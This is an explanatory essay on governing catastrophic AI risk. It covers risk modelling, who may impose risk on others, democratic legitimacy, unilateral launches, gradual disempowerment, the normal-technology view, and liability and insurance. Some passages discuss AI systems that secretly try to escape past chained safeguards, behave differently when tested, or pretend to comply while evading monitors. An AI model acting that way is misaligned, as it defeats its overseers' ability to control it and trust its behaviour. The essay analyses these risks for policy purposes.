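Carpenter and colleagues want to borrow a technique from terrorism insurance. US officials send insurers detailed descriptions of hypothetical attacks and ask what each would cost them. One describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the amount of explosive and the wind direction. The insurers cannot look up past losses from such an attack, but they know which buildings they cover and how many people work there.

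For AI, one team would write scenarios in similar detail, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probabilities and costs. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the teams would repeat the exercise. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. Each round should move some catastrophes from the third group to the second. They think the exercise could reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because a vague danger may look less likely once someone has to describe every step.

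Keeping the teams apart is sensible, since people who have invented a vivid story may find it too believable. The method should work best for attacks on power grids or banks, where insurers know what is at stake. They have no similar knowledge to use in pricing a permanent loss of control over AI. Carpenter and colleagues concede that the process cannot eliminate the deepest uncertainty.

Engineers have faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimated the chance of each and combined the estimates. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts to ask whether analysts could do the same for AI. The European Union's code of practice already calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of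 the art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what that is.

The workshop report compares two approaches to estimating risk that researchers have developed mainly for AI-assisted cyberattacks. In the first, analysts choose a scenario and estimate how often attackers try it, how likely they are to complete each step and how much damage they would do. Past attacks provide a baseline, and experts use test results to judge how much AI would change each figure. In the second, analysts draw a network of causes, including defences, and use it to calculate the chance that harm exceeds a chosen level. The network makes it easier to show how one cause affects several others, but its standard form cannot represent feedback, such as defenders responding to an attack. It also becomes unwieldy as analysts add more causes.

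Jackson and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the inputs. Tests show whether a system has an ability, but not how often people will use that ability to cause harm, and some systems may behave differently when they detect a test. Incident reports often leave out what the AI contributed. Experts need this missing information to make sensible estimates, so consulting them does not avoid the problem. The 1975 method also assumed that engineers could list the ways a reactor might fail, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI.

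Most current models also treat the steps as independent. Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is rarely justified, and it could be badly wrong for loss of control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system must get past five safeguards to escape and has a 10 percent chance of passing each one. If the chances are independent, its chance of escaping is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the system is secretly trying to escape, in which case it has a 90 percent chance of passing each safeguard. If it is not trying, it has about a 6 percent chance at each. The overall chance of passing any one safeguard is still 10 percent, but the chance of escape is now about 3 percent. Accurate data on each safeguard separately would not distinguish the two cases.

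## Who has the authority to expose everyone to the risk

Even a reliable estimate of the risk would not settle who may accept it on other people's behalf. In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Fortune, 2025). He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making such decisions (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). Congress had not required commercial developers to test their systems for safety, so the companies largely policed themselves.

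In a September 2026 interview, published by CBS News as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei called it "very strange" that a private company was building AI. He did not want to hand it to a single government, which could abuse it as easily as a company could, but he favoured some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments.

A democratic decision depends on who takes part, who frames the choice, how expert knowledge reaches voters, what a majority may do to everyone else, and how people can later undo the result. Each of these becomes hard to settle when one company or country can endanger the whole world. A more basic problem is that a vote can authorize such a risk only if someone is entitled to impose it at all.

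### Imposing risk on other people

People choose some risks for themselves, such as eating too much saturated fat. Shrader-Frechette (1998) observes in *Risk* that others, such as living near a liquefied gas plant, tend to come from someone else's decision. A superintelligence that might kill everyone is an extreme case of imposed risk, because nobody could avoid the risk by refusing to use the product.

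A rule that nobody may endanger other people without their consent would forbid driving. In 2019 about 1 in 53,000 Americans died as a pedestrian hit by a motor vehicle, and hardly any of them had agreed to the risk. Almost everything people do puts somebody in slight danger, so the rule would forbid almost everything, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis.

One remedy is to apply the right only above a certain probability. The pedestrian's risk comes to about 1 in 5,300 over ten years. The 1 percent risk in Jones's spending model is 53 times as large, so a limit between the two would allow cars and forbid the AI. But *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, says nobody has found a credible way to derive such a limit. It also says that ignoring the benefits would be implausible. For example, an ambulance driver may take risks on a crowded street that a teenager racing his friends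 may not.

Another remedy is to let people impose risks if they compensate those whose rights they infringe. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with this too, and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can justify a threshold. Compensation would also be impossible after extinction.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override it. He thinks exposure is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. For example, a pedestrian who never drives still benefits from ambulances, buses and deliveries, and she would be allowed to impose similar risks on others if she bought a car. Hansson later added that she should have as much influence over her exposure as everyone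 in her position could have without losing the benefits that justify it.

Launching a superintelligence today would be hard to justify under Hansson's test. Most of the people exposed have no influence over the developer, could never impose a comparable risk on it, and have no guarantee of sharing the benefits. If only a tenth of the population received longer lives, as in the earlier example, a launch would fail the test even at a low risk, because nine people in ten would gain nothing. The test does not rule out every launch, since a developer could improve its case by sharing the benefits and giving the public some control.

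The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon judges an action by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. He compares the burdens on individuals and does not add up small burdens across many people. In his best-known example, a technician at a television station is trapped under equipment and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. No viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his, so the station must rescue him, however many viewers would be disappointed.

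Driving is hard to justify under this theory, because cars will certainly kill some people, and no driver would lose as much by walking instead as a pedestrian loses by being killed. Some of Scanlon's followers therefore compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will die. Each person can then weigh a small risk against a lifetime's use of the roads, and few have good reason to object. Scanlon himself argued in 1998 that people may do dangerous things if they take reasonable precautions, because a stricter principle would restrict everyone's life too much.

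Comparing people's prospects does not clearly favour either side in the case of AI. A healthy child could object to a 20 percent chance of dying for the sake of medical advances that might arrive more safely within her lifetime. A man dying of cancer could object just as strongly to waiting. To side with the child, a follower of Scanlon needs the further principle that a sick person's need for treatment does not entitle him to endanger his neighbours to get it. Most people believe this about ordinary medicine. The appeal to reasonable precautions is also difficult to apply, because nobody can yet say what launching a superintelligence carefully would involve, as engineers can for driving.

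In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) attributes the puzzles to treating risk only as a matter of probability. He contrasts this with a view of risk based on how abnormal the harm would be. If a careful driver hits someone, there is usually a special explanation, such as a failed brake. But suppose a man loads one of a gun's million chambers at random, aims at a stranger and pulls the trigger. If the gun goes off, nothing abnormal has happened, since landing on the loaded chamber was as normal as landing on any other. This could explain why pulling the trigger is wrong and driving is not, even if driving is more likely to kill. The view would also count against a developer who estimates a tiny risk but cannot explain why the system should remain under control.

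### What a majority may impose

Suppose the whole world votes on launching a system with a 10 percent chance of killing everybody, and 60 percent of 8 billion people vote in favour. The launch would endanger the 3.2 billion people who voted against it, with 320 million expected deaths among them. A majority has no right to order the execution of 320 million opponents. Yet elected governments impose deadly risks on people who voted against them, for example by raising speed limits or going to war.

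The majority in this example has a reasonable defence. It accepts the same risk that it imposes, so it is not sacrificing other people to save itself. Requiring unanimous consent would let one person in 8 billion block a technology that might cure everyone else. People would also die during a delay, as Bostrom emphasizes in his life-expectancy argument.

But people who face the same risk can have very different amounts to lose, as an 80-year-old and an 8-year-old would here. Majority rule also relies on conditions that the launch could destroy. The losers of an election can accept the result because they keep their basic rights and may win next time. After a permanent loss of control, no later vote could reverse the decision, even if members of the majority had changed their minds.

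Requiring a 90 percent majority would still leave 800 million people exposed against their will. A majority seems justified in accepting a small risk with widely shared benefits, as electorates do when they build roads. Its authority to impose a 10 percent chance of death on people who refused seems much harder to defend.

Amodei rejects comparing AI risk to "a roll of the dice" because he thinks the danger depends on what companies and governments do, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. If he is right, people who voted for a launch would also be trusting particular developers to behave well afterwards, and they would need some way to withdraw that trust.

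A vote against launching is easier to reverse than a vote for it. In 1978 Austrians voted, by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, not to open a nuclear power station that was already complete. Supporters of nuclear power later tried to reopen the question and failed, but they could keep trying. This difference is a reason to require a larger majority for launching than for waiting, although a pause can last longer than the people who voted for it intended.

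### People without a vote

No institution could hold that worldwide vote. More likely, one company or one country would make the decision, and even a unanimous vote in the United States would represent only about 4 percent of the people at risk.

Many political theorists think everyone affected by a decision should have some say in it. Governments regularly violate this principle, but foreigners sometimes have a remedy. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the Pacific. France kept testing that year and the next, then announced it would stop testing in the atmosphere, and the court closed the cases. The two governments had time to apply pressure because no single test did irreparable harm to either country. Countries that objected to the launch of a superintelligence would have to prevent it, because the launch itself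 could do irreparable harm.

Amodei's combination of elected governments would represent more people than a single country could, but it would leave out people without democratic governments. Including their governments might not help, since a dictator's consent is poor evidence that his subjects agree.

Around 30 percent of the world's people are under 18. Adults normally decide for them, on the assumption that parents know their children's interests and care about them. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed giving parents extra votes on their children's behalf. This would make children count for more in elections, but parents could still face a conflict of interest over AI. Under Bostrom's timing formula, the best launch date is earlier for parents than for their children.

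People who do not exist yet can have representatives. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but cannot overrule them. A similar official could take part in decisions about AI, but future people could not correct or dismiss a commissioner who misunderstood their interests.

The interests of later generations are also unclear. In Jones's model, concern for them can favour either a risky launch or caution, depending partly on whether a safer launch later would bring the same benefits. Two commissioners who disagree about that could both sincerely claim to represent the unborn.

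On a person-affecting view, people who never exist because of extinction have no complaint. The view is less reassuring about a permanent loss of control that people survive, because children born afterwards would be real people living under arrangements they never chose and could not change.

### Who frames the choice

Whoever chooses the question can influence the answer. Suppose 45 percent of voters want to launch a system now, 35 percent want to wait for proof that it is safe, and 20 percent never want it launched. Launching now gets the most votes on a ballot with all three options. But if the only options are launching now and waiting, the people who never want the system would vote to wait, and waiting would win 55 to 45. A developer that asks the public only what values the system should have leaves out the choice between launching now and waiting, which it would lose in this example.

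Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. The company worked with a nonprofit to consult about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide its model, Claude. Anthropic kept control over whether and how to use their answers, and did not ask them whether to build such systems. Amodei said in November 2026 that he had consistently called for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. The newsletter responds that any such process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology. It also quotes him as saying that representative government might one day contribute to Claude's principles, but that he would not involve it today because legislation is so slow.

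This is a good objection to treating consultation as permission. Obsolete goes further and claims that the public would never vote to build human-level AI. Polls can test this prediction only roughly, because people's answers depend on what they think the options are.

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned, and 10 percent were more excited. The question was about AI in general, so the answers reflect worries about jobs and misinformation as well as catastrophe.

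In a more pointed question that spring, Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. The only drawback of the rules mentioned in the question was slower progress, so the result doesn't show whether people would still want them if another country moved ahead.

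In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, surveyed 2,000 American adults about "superhuman" AI. Only 5 percent wanted fast, unregulated development, while 64 percent said either that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it. The 64 percent includes people who would welcome a safe superintelligence as well as people who reject the idea. This figure does not show how strong a proof respondents would demand or how long they would wait for it.

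All three polls suggest that Americans want more caution than companies would choose on their own. None shows that Americans would reject superintelligence under all conditions, and the polls provide no evidence about the views of the other 96 percent of the world's population.

### Knowledge and authority

A column in Townhall, a conservative American outlet, argues that the public should not vote on technological innovation, because voters cannot imagine much beyond what already exists and would reject most advances out of fear. It accepts that a vote can make a decision legitimate, but denies that a vote makes it competent. Companies, it argues, have to answer to customers through what they buy, and to a government that regulates the effects of innovation.

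This argument has some merit, since people often fear unfamiliar technologies more than familiar ones that kill more people, and a country that held a referendum on every invention would have fewer inventions. But buying a chatbot subscription does not mean consenting to a superintelligence, any more than buying electricity means consenting to a nuclear reactor with no containment building. Customers also have to survive a bad product to punish the company that made it. According to the column, democracy does belong in decisions about who holds power and how far that power reaches, and building a system that people might be unable to control is arguably one of those decisions.

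Even if AI researchers are much better than voters at judging whether a system is safe, it does not follow that they may decide for everyone. As Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, the political philosopher David Estlund calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know better than her patient which treatment would work, but she needs his permission to operate. Estlund still thinks knowledge matters. He defends democracy partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, so his argument does not support uninformed voting.

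Some philosophers are more willing to give power to those who know more. Jason Brennan, for example, argues that many voters' incompetence justifies restricting who takes part in politics. Robert Dahl, answering older versions of this idea, argued that no identifiable group had shown the knowledge and virtue needed to rule. Hélène Landemore argues that a varied group that deliberates together can outperform individual experts, because its members notice different things. Dahl's argument seems especially strong for AI, because experts' estimates of the risk differ so widely.

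Experts and voters can also divide the work. Researchers are better placed to estimate how often a test misses dangerous behaviour, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk to a child is worth accepting for a faster cure for her grandfather. How to act when the evidence is inconclusive is also partly a question of values.

Experts may also underrate the chance that they are wrong. Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that other people may see this chance as a dominant part of the risk. He takes a wide gap between expert and public opinion as a sign that society has failed to divide its intellectual work properly, and the experts could be at fault as easily as the public. A developer who says the public overestimates a danger should therefore be able to explain what would show that the developer had underestimated it.

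Researchers who study existential risk have faced a similar challenge. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field's most influential work rests on three uncommon beliefs: the total view, transhumanism (the belief that it is valuable to explore forms of life beyond the human), and strong longtermism (which in some situations requires people to do whatever is expected to be best for the distant future). In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers endorsed consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes the total view. When a transhumanist association surveyed its members in 2007, 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men. Wealthy technology investors have funded much of the research on existential risk, and most of it is done at a few elite universities and in the San Francisco Bay Area.

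These beliefs can affect the conclusions through the definition of an existential catastrophe. Under Bostrom's early definitions, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered one, because it never reached its full potential. Most people would probably consider that future a success, but anyone who accepts the definitions has to count a permanent ban on superintelligence as a possible existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might go extinct from judgments about whether extinction, or any particular kind of future, would be good or bad. They also want a wider range of people to judge the policies the field recommends, since a badly chosen response might itself do great harm.

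Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular belief may still be true. Their argument also does less to undermine fears of AI than it might seem, because a person can reject all three beliefs and still object to being killed, and Jones's case for heavy spending on safety gives future generations no weight. The argument is more effective against letting any small group decide what counts as a good future for humanity, and this applies to AI companies at least as much as to the academics who worry about them. Landemore defines an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce, and the people who run the leading AI companies clearly fit that definition.

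### One developer is enough

Even careful and well-meaning developers can produce a bad outcome if each can act alone. Suppose five developers independently assess the same dangerous system, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one launches is 41 percent. With ten developers it would be 65 percent, and with twenty, 88 percent.

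When any one of several people can expose everyone to a risk, the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic. Among people estimating the same risk, the most optimistic is likely to have underestimated it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. They recommend that anyone able to act alone give weight to the fact that others with similar evidence have chosen not to.

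The five developers could instead agree to launch only if enough of them thought the system safe. The table also covers the opposite mistake, under the assumption that each developer has a 10 percent chance of judging a safe system to be dangerous.

| Developers who must judge it safe (illustration) | Chance of launching a dangerous system | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
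| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A simple majority makes both mistakes rare. If a catastrophe would be much worse than a delay, requiring four of the five votes makes sense, since it cuts the chance of launching a dangerous system to about 1 in 2,200. Requiring all five cuts that chance further, but a single pessimist could then keep a safe system from everyone.

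These figures assume that the developers make independent errors. If they all rely on the same test and a dangerous system can pass it, all five will be wrong, and a vote among them will not help. The figures also leave out financial incentives. A company that expects a rival to launch next month has a reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably, which could push its chance of error well above 10 percent. If each developer's chance of error is 20 percent, the chance that at least one of the five launches rises to 67 percent.

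The same arithmetic applies to countries. Four governments may each hold a careful democratic debate and decide to wait, but everyone is still exposed to the risk if a fifth goes ahead. This weakens the case for acting alone, but governments and companies also use it to argue against stopping alone. Amodei told CBS News in September 2026 that he opposes a complete ban partly because he expects other countries, including authoritarian ones, to build the technology anyway.

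If five AI companies decided as a group, they might prevent a reckless launch, but even a unanimous decision would not give them authority over everyone else.

### Losing control without a decision

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people might also lose control without anyone launching a dangerous system. A hospital might let an AI system schedule its operations, a bank might let one approve loans, and a ministry might let one draft regulations. Each system would do the job better or more cheaply than the people it replaced. If people handed over 5 percent of their remaining decisions every year (an invented rate), after 20 years they would still make 36 percent of the decisions they make now, and after 50 years, 8 percent.

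Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve human interests partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. Ordinary people can therefore exert influence between elections by striking, resigning or refusing orders. A government that collected most of its revenue from automated companies and used automated police would have less to fear from its citizens. Companies could then use their wealth to obtain laws that favoured further automation, which citizens would have less power to oppose.

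Voters could prevent this loss of human influence by restricting automation in government or claiming a share of the companies' profits while they still had the power to do so, and AI advisers might help them understand what was happening. But each decision to delegate work to AI can be sensible on its own. A company that refuses to automate may lose business to one that does, and a minister who compares the cost of an AI system with the cost of her staff will not see a small loss of human influence in the figures. Because the change would happen through many separate decisions, there would be no obvious occasion to vote on it as a whole.

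Obsolete accepts that letting human surgeons operate could become unethical if machines were always better. But it distinguishes sharply between individuals handing over particular decisions and a few technologists making that choice permanently for everyone. Gradual disempowerment falls between these cases, because millions of people could each choose freely and together produce a permanent result that none of them had chosen.

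Democracies already delegate considerable power to unelected bodies, such as central banks and courts. Rost explains that this works because legislatures can monitor those bodies, judge their performance and take the power back. If an AI system understood its supervisors far better than they understood it, all three would become harder, because each depends on people being able to tell what the system is doing. The problem would remain even if the system were entirely benevolent. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it.

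A legislature could make important delegations expire unless it voted to renew them. This would give legislators an occasion to hold the vote that never took place, but they could realistically reject renewal only if enough people still knew how to do the delegated work.

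## The case that ordinary policy can cope

A law that makes delegated powers expire is an ordinary tool of government. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who distrust probability estimates for AI catastrophe, say they think such tools can handle AI's risks in general. Electricity, a normal technology in their sense, transformed the world over decades, so people had time to notice problems and write rules. They expect AI to follow a similar course and think people can stay in control of it without technical breakthroughs or drastic new laws.

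### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it and getting people to use them. Inventions can come quickly, but the other two steps take decades. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had still done little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. Progress is also slow where mistakes can do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero played against itself and within a few hours was better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone.

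Slow adoption gives regulators time, but it would not stop a capable system from seizing control. On this risk, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. In their account, people lose control when a capable system first gains power and then uses it against them. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent such a system from gaining power, so they try to prevent it from using that power against people by giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping it from gaining power. For example, a bank that lets an AI make payments can limit the size of each one, install separate software that halts the system if it behaves oddly, and have people audit the accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*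 that many such limits lie outside the AI, so it cannot escape them just by improving its own design.

People who think ordinary policy can cope also expect companies to weed out dangerous systems before giving them important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and would certainly not put it in charge of a factory.

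This is a good answer to the fear of a system that takes its instructions too literally, but it is less convincing about one that understands what people want and pretends to comply. A company that promotes well-behaved systems would also promote those that pretend well. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, which developers can address by inspecting a system's internal workings, using other AI systems to watch it, and relying on further defences if it gets past them. That may be enough, but only if detection keeps up with deception and the outside limits hold against a system that may be very good at finding software flaws.

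Competition might tempt companies to skip these precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulators have dealt with this problem before, in meatpacking, mining and aviation. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did best. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after regulators revoked its licence, and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation has worked less well for social media, partly because it is much harder to trace a teenager's depression to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car. A permanent loss of control over AI might be easy to trace, but it would then be too late for regulators to act.

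### Resilience and evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm. They gave examples in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026).

One ordinary policy is the bug bounty, in which a software company pays anyone who finds and reports a security flaw, so that it can fix the flaw before a criminal exploits it. This works whether the criminal would have found the flaw by hand or with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would extend bounties beyond technology companies, and would help schools, hospitals and power grids use AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems. They point out that automated tools have been finding flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders used them more effectively because they had better access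 to the systems they were protecting. Even so, in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

Their other main example is bioterrorism. AI might help a terrorist design a dangerous virus, but he would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that sell custom genetic material can screen orders and refuse dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a decade try to order something dangerous and screening stops 60 percent, so four succeed. If AI raised attempts to 30 but better screening stopped 90 percent, only three would succeed.

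That would be an improvement if each success caused a local outbreak, but not much of one if any of the three could kill most of humanity. Resilience works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from, although the same defences may also make the worst outcomes less likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could help to show whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements all but ruled it out. For AI, governments could fund research on how criminals use it, require companies to report incidents, and protect whistleblowers. These policies make sense on almost any view of the risk. But AI is harder to study safely than an asteroid, because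 the most informative way to study a superintelligence would be to build one, which could itself be dangerous.

Governments have been slow to do any of this. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the US federal government is bad at all three. When they wrote, it had not taken concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. So they claim that ordinary policy could cope if governments practised it properly, which is close to Leigh's view that the main failure is political.

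### Why restrictions might make things worse

Non-proliferation policies are meant to limit how many people or countries have powerful AI. They include licences for developers, bans on publishing model weights and controls on exporting chips. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chip controls as fairly modest, but they think a serious attempt to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would fail and do damage.

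Countries can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are public and rivals can match the leading models within months. As training became cheaper, a government would need ever more intrusive powers to limit AI's spread, perhaps including control over what researchers could publish. If these restrictions failed, a society that had relied on them would have few other defences. Restrictions might also leave everyone dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw would expose them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

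They set a high bar for what they call extraordinary intervention. A policy is more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal democratic procedures. The second criterion makes sense for misuse, since a company that sells a useful tool is not directly responsible when a terrorist abuses it. But a developer that lost control of its own system would be directly responsible, so by this criterion restricting it would need less justification.

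Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some policies would help in one future and do harm in another.

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is possible and hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and early warning | Helps | Helps |
| Making powerful models widely available | Helps defenders and competition | Could make a dangerous system harder to contain |
| Restricting powerful models to a few developers | Concentrates power and weakens defences | Could help contain the danger |

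They recommend the first policy without reservation. They would also pursue the second cautiously, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But publishing model weights is irreversible, so a government that changed its mind could stop only later releases.

### Who benefits from the warnings

Some critics object to the debate about superintelligence itself. James O'Sullivan, who studies technology and culture at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that it draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is monitored by an algorithm. He complains that a US executive order on AI mentioned labour and civil rights but placed its strongest requirements on developers of very large models.

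He also thinks the warnings serve the companies that issue them. If superintelligence is coming and could destroy humanity, the people building it can present themselves as reluctant guardians who need enormous investment and little interference. Each company can then justify hurrying by pointing to a less careful rival. In September 2026, Donald Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) gives this remark as an example of language that distorts public understanding and policy. The same month, Senator Josh Hawley complained that AI executives were predicting the end of the world while asking for an exemption from antitrust law.

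The objection is a good reason to distrust policies that companies propose. A licence that only three companies can afford would protect those companies whether or not it protected anyone else. But the objection does not show that the risk is small, since someone can profit from a true warning. Many people who issue warnings have no company to protect and favour policies that would hurt the industry. After Meta's chief AI officer warned that people might lose control of superintelligence, a member of Congress called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

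Independent audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would help a government both protect warehouse workers and prevent a catastrophe. Officials' time is limited, but the government does not have to choose between the two goals.

### Making developers pay

Legal liability gives developers a reason to take precautions even when people disagree about the size of the risk. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated can act on that view, but it would have to pay damages if its system caused harm.

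Under the ordinary law of negligence, a claimant must show that a company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. In *Panel*, Keith (2026) reports on a congressional discussion of how this applies to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Aaron Rieke, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, said that lawyers would pursue the company rather than the model, and that courts would examine the company's conduct.

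A company that took every reasonable precaution would not be negligent, no matter how much damage its AI system did. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, therefore questions whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the danger to third parties. The usual solution is strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts already apply strict liability to people who use explosives.

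Even strict liability requires someone to hold responsible. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, three Harvard scholars compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law. The owner of a dangerous dog answered for what it did, but wolves were dangerous and nobody could control them, so people set out to eliminate them. A superintelligence that had escaped control would be like the wolves, except that people might be unable to eliminate it.

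Liability fails most completely for the largest harms. Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and after a permanent loss of control the survivors might have no court that could enforce a judgment. The damage from a smaller catastrophe could still exceed everything the developer owns. A developer worth $100 billion would lose the same amount whether it caused $100 billion or $10 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent the additional damage.

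### Punitive damages for a narrow escape

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes a partial solution to uninsurable risks in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). These are risks of harm so large that no court could collect the compensation and no insurer could cover it. Weil argues that when an AI system causes a modest accident that reveals a risk of something much worse, the court should make the developer pay punitive damages for that risk as well. Courts usually award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil would not require either.

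In an example with invented numbers, a developer with $100 billion deploys a system that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. Valuing each life at $14.2 million puts the loss at $14.2 trillion and the expected loss at $1.42 billion. There is also a 10 percent chance that the same fault causes a minor accident with $50 million of damage.

Under strict liability, the developer's expected payment is $5 million for the minor accident and $10 million for the catastrophe, since it can pay at most $100 billion. The $15 million total is about 1 percent of the expected harm. A $200 million precaution that halved both chances would prevent more than $700 million of expected harm but save the developer only $7.5 million in expected payments, so the developer would have no financial reason to buy it.

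Under Weil's approach, the developer would pay for the missing $1.41 billion through damages for the minor accident. Because that accident happens only one time in ten, the court would have to award ten times that amount, or $14.1 billion. The developer's expected liability would then equal the full expected harm of $1.425 billion, and taking the precaution would reduce that liability by about $712 million.

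The award in this example is 282 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so the award might not survive an appeal. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, which brings back the disagreement that liability seemed to avoid.

For extinction, the developer's assets again limit what punitive damages can cover. At $14.2 million each, 8 billion lives are worth about $114,000 trillion. If the developer can pay $100 billion and the warning accident has a 10 percent chance, punitive damages could fully cover an extinction risk of at most about 1 in 11 million. Jones's baseline risk of 1 percent is more than 100,000 times larger. A system that concealed its faults until it was too powerful to stop would cause no minor accident for a court to punish.

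### Insurance and the state

Governments could also require developers to carry insurance. The panel that Keith describes discussed copying the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed American nuclear power since 1957. Each nuclear site must have about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country must contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide how to deal with the remaining losses.

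Under a similar scheme for AI, insurers could inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Companies that shared the cost of one another's accidents would also have a reason to report a reckless competitor. But insurers understand reactors far better than superintelligence, and nuclear insurers' losses are capped.

The limit gives an operator little financial reason to prevent an accident from becoming ten times worse, because it will never pay more than its share of $16 billion. But removing the limit would not ensure that operators could pay. Japan sets no cap on what a nuclear operator owes, yet the Fukushima accident in 2011 cost more than the Tokyo Electric Power Company could pay, and the government had to rescue the company. The state is the final insurer with or without a limit. It could charge AI developers for this backing in advance, much like the tax on chips that Jones suggests,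 but it would have to set the price without reliable probabilities. It also could not pay out after a catastrophe that destroyed it.

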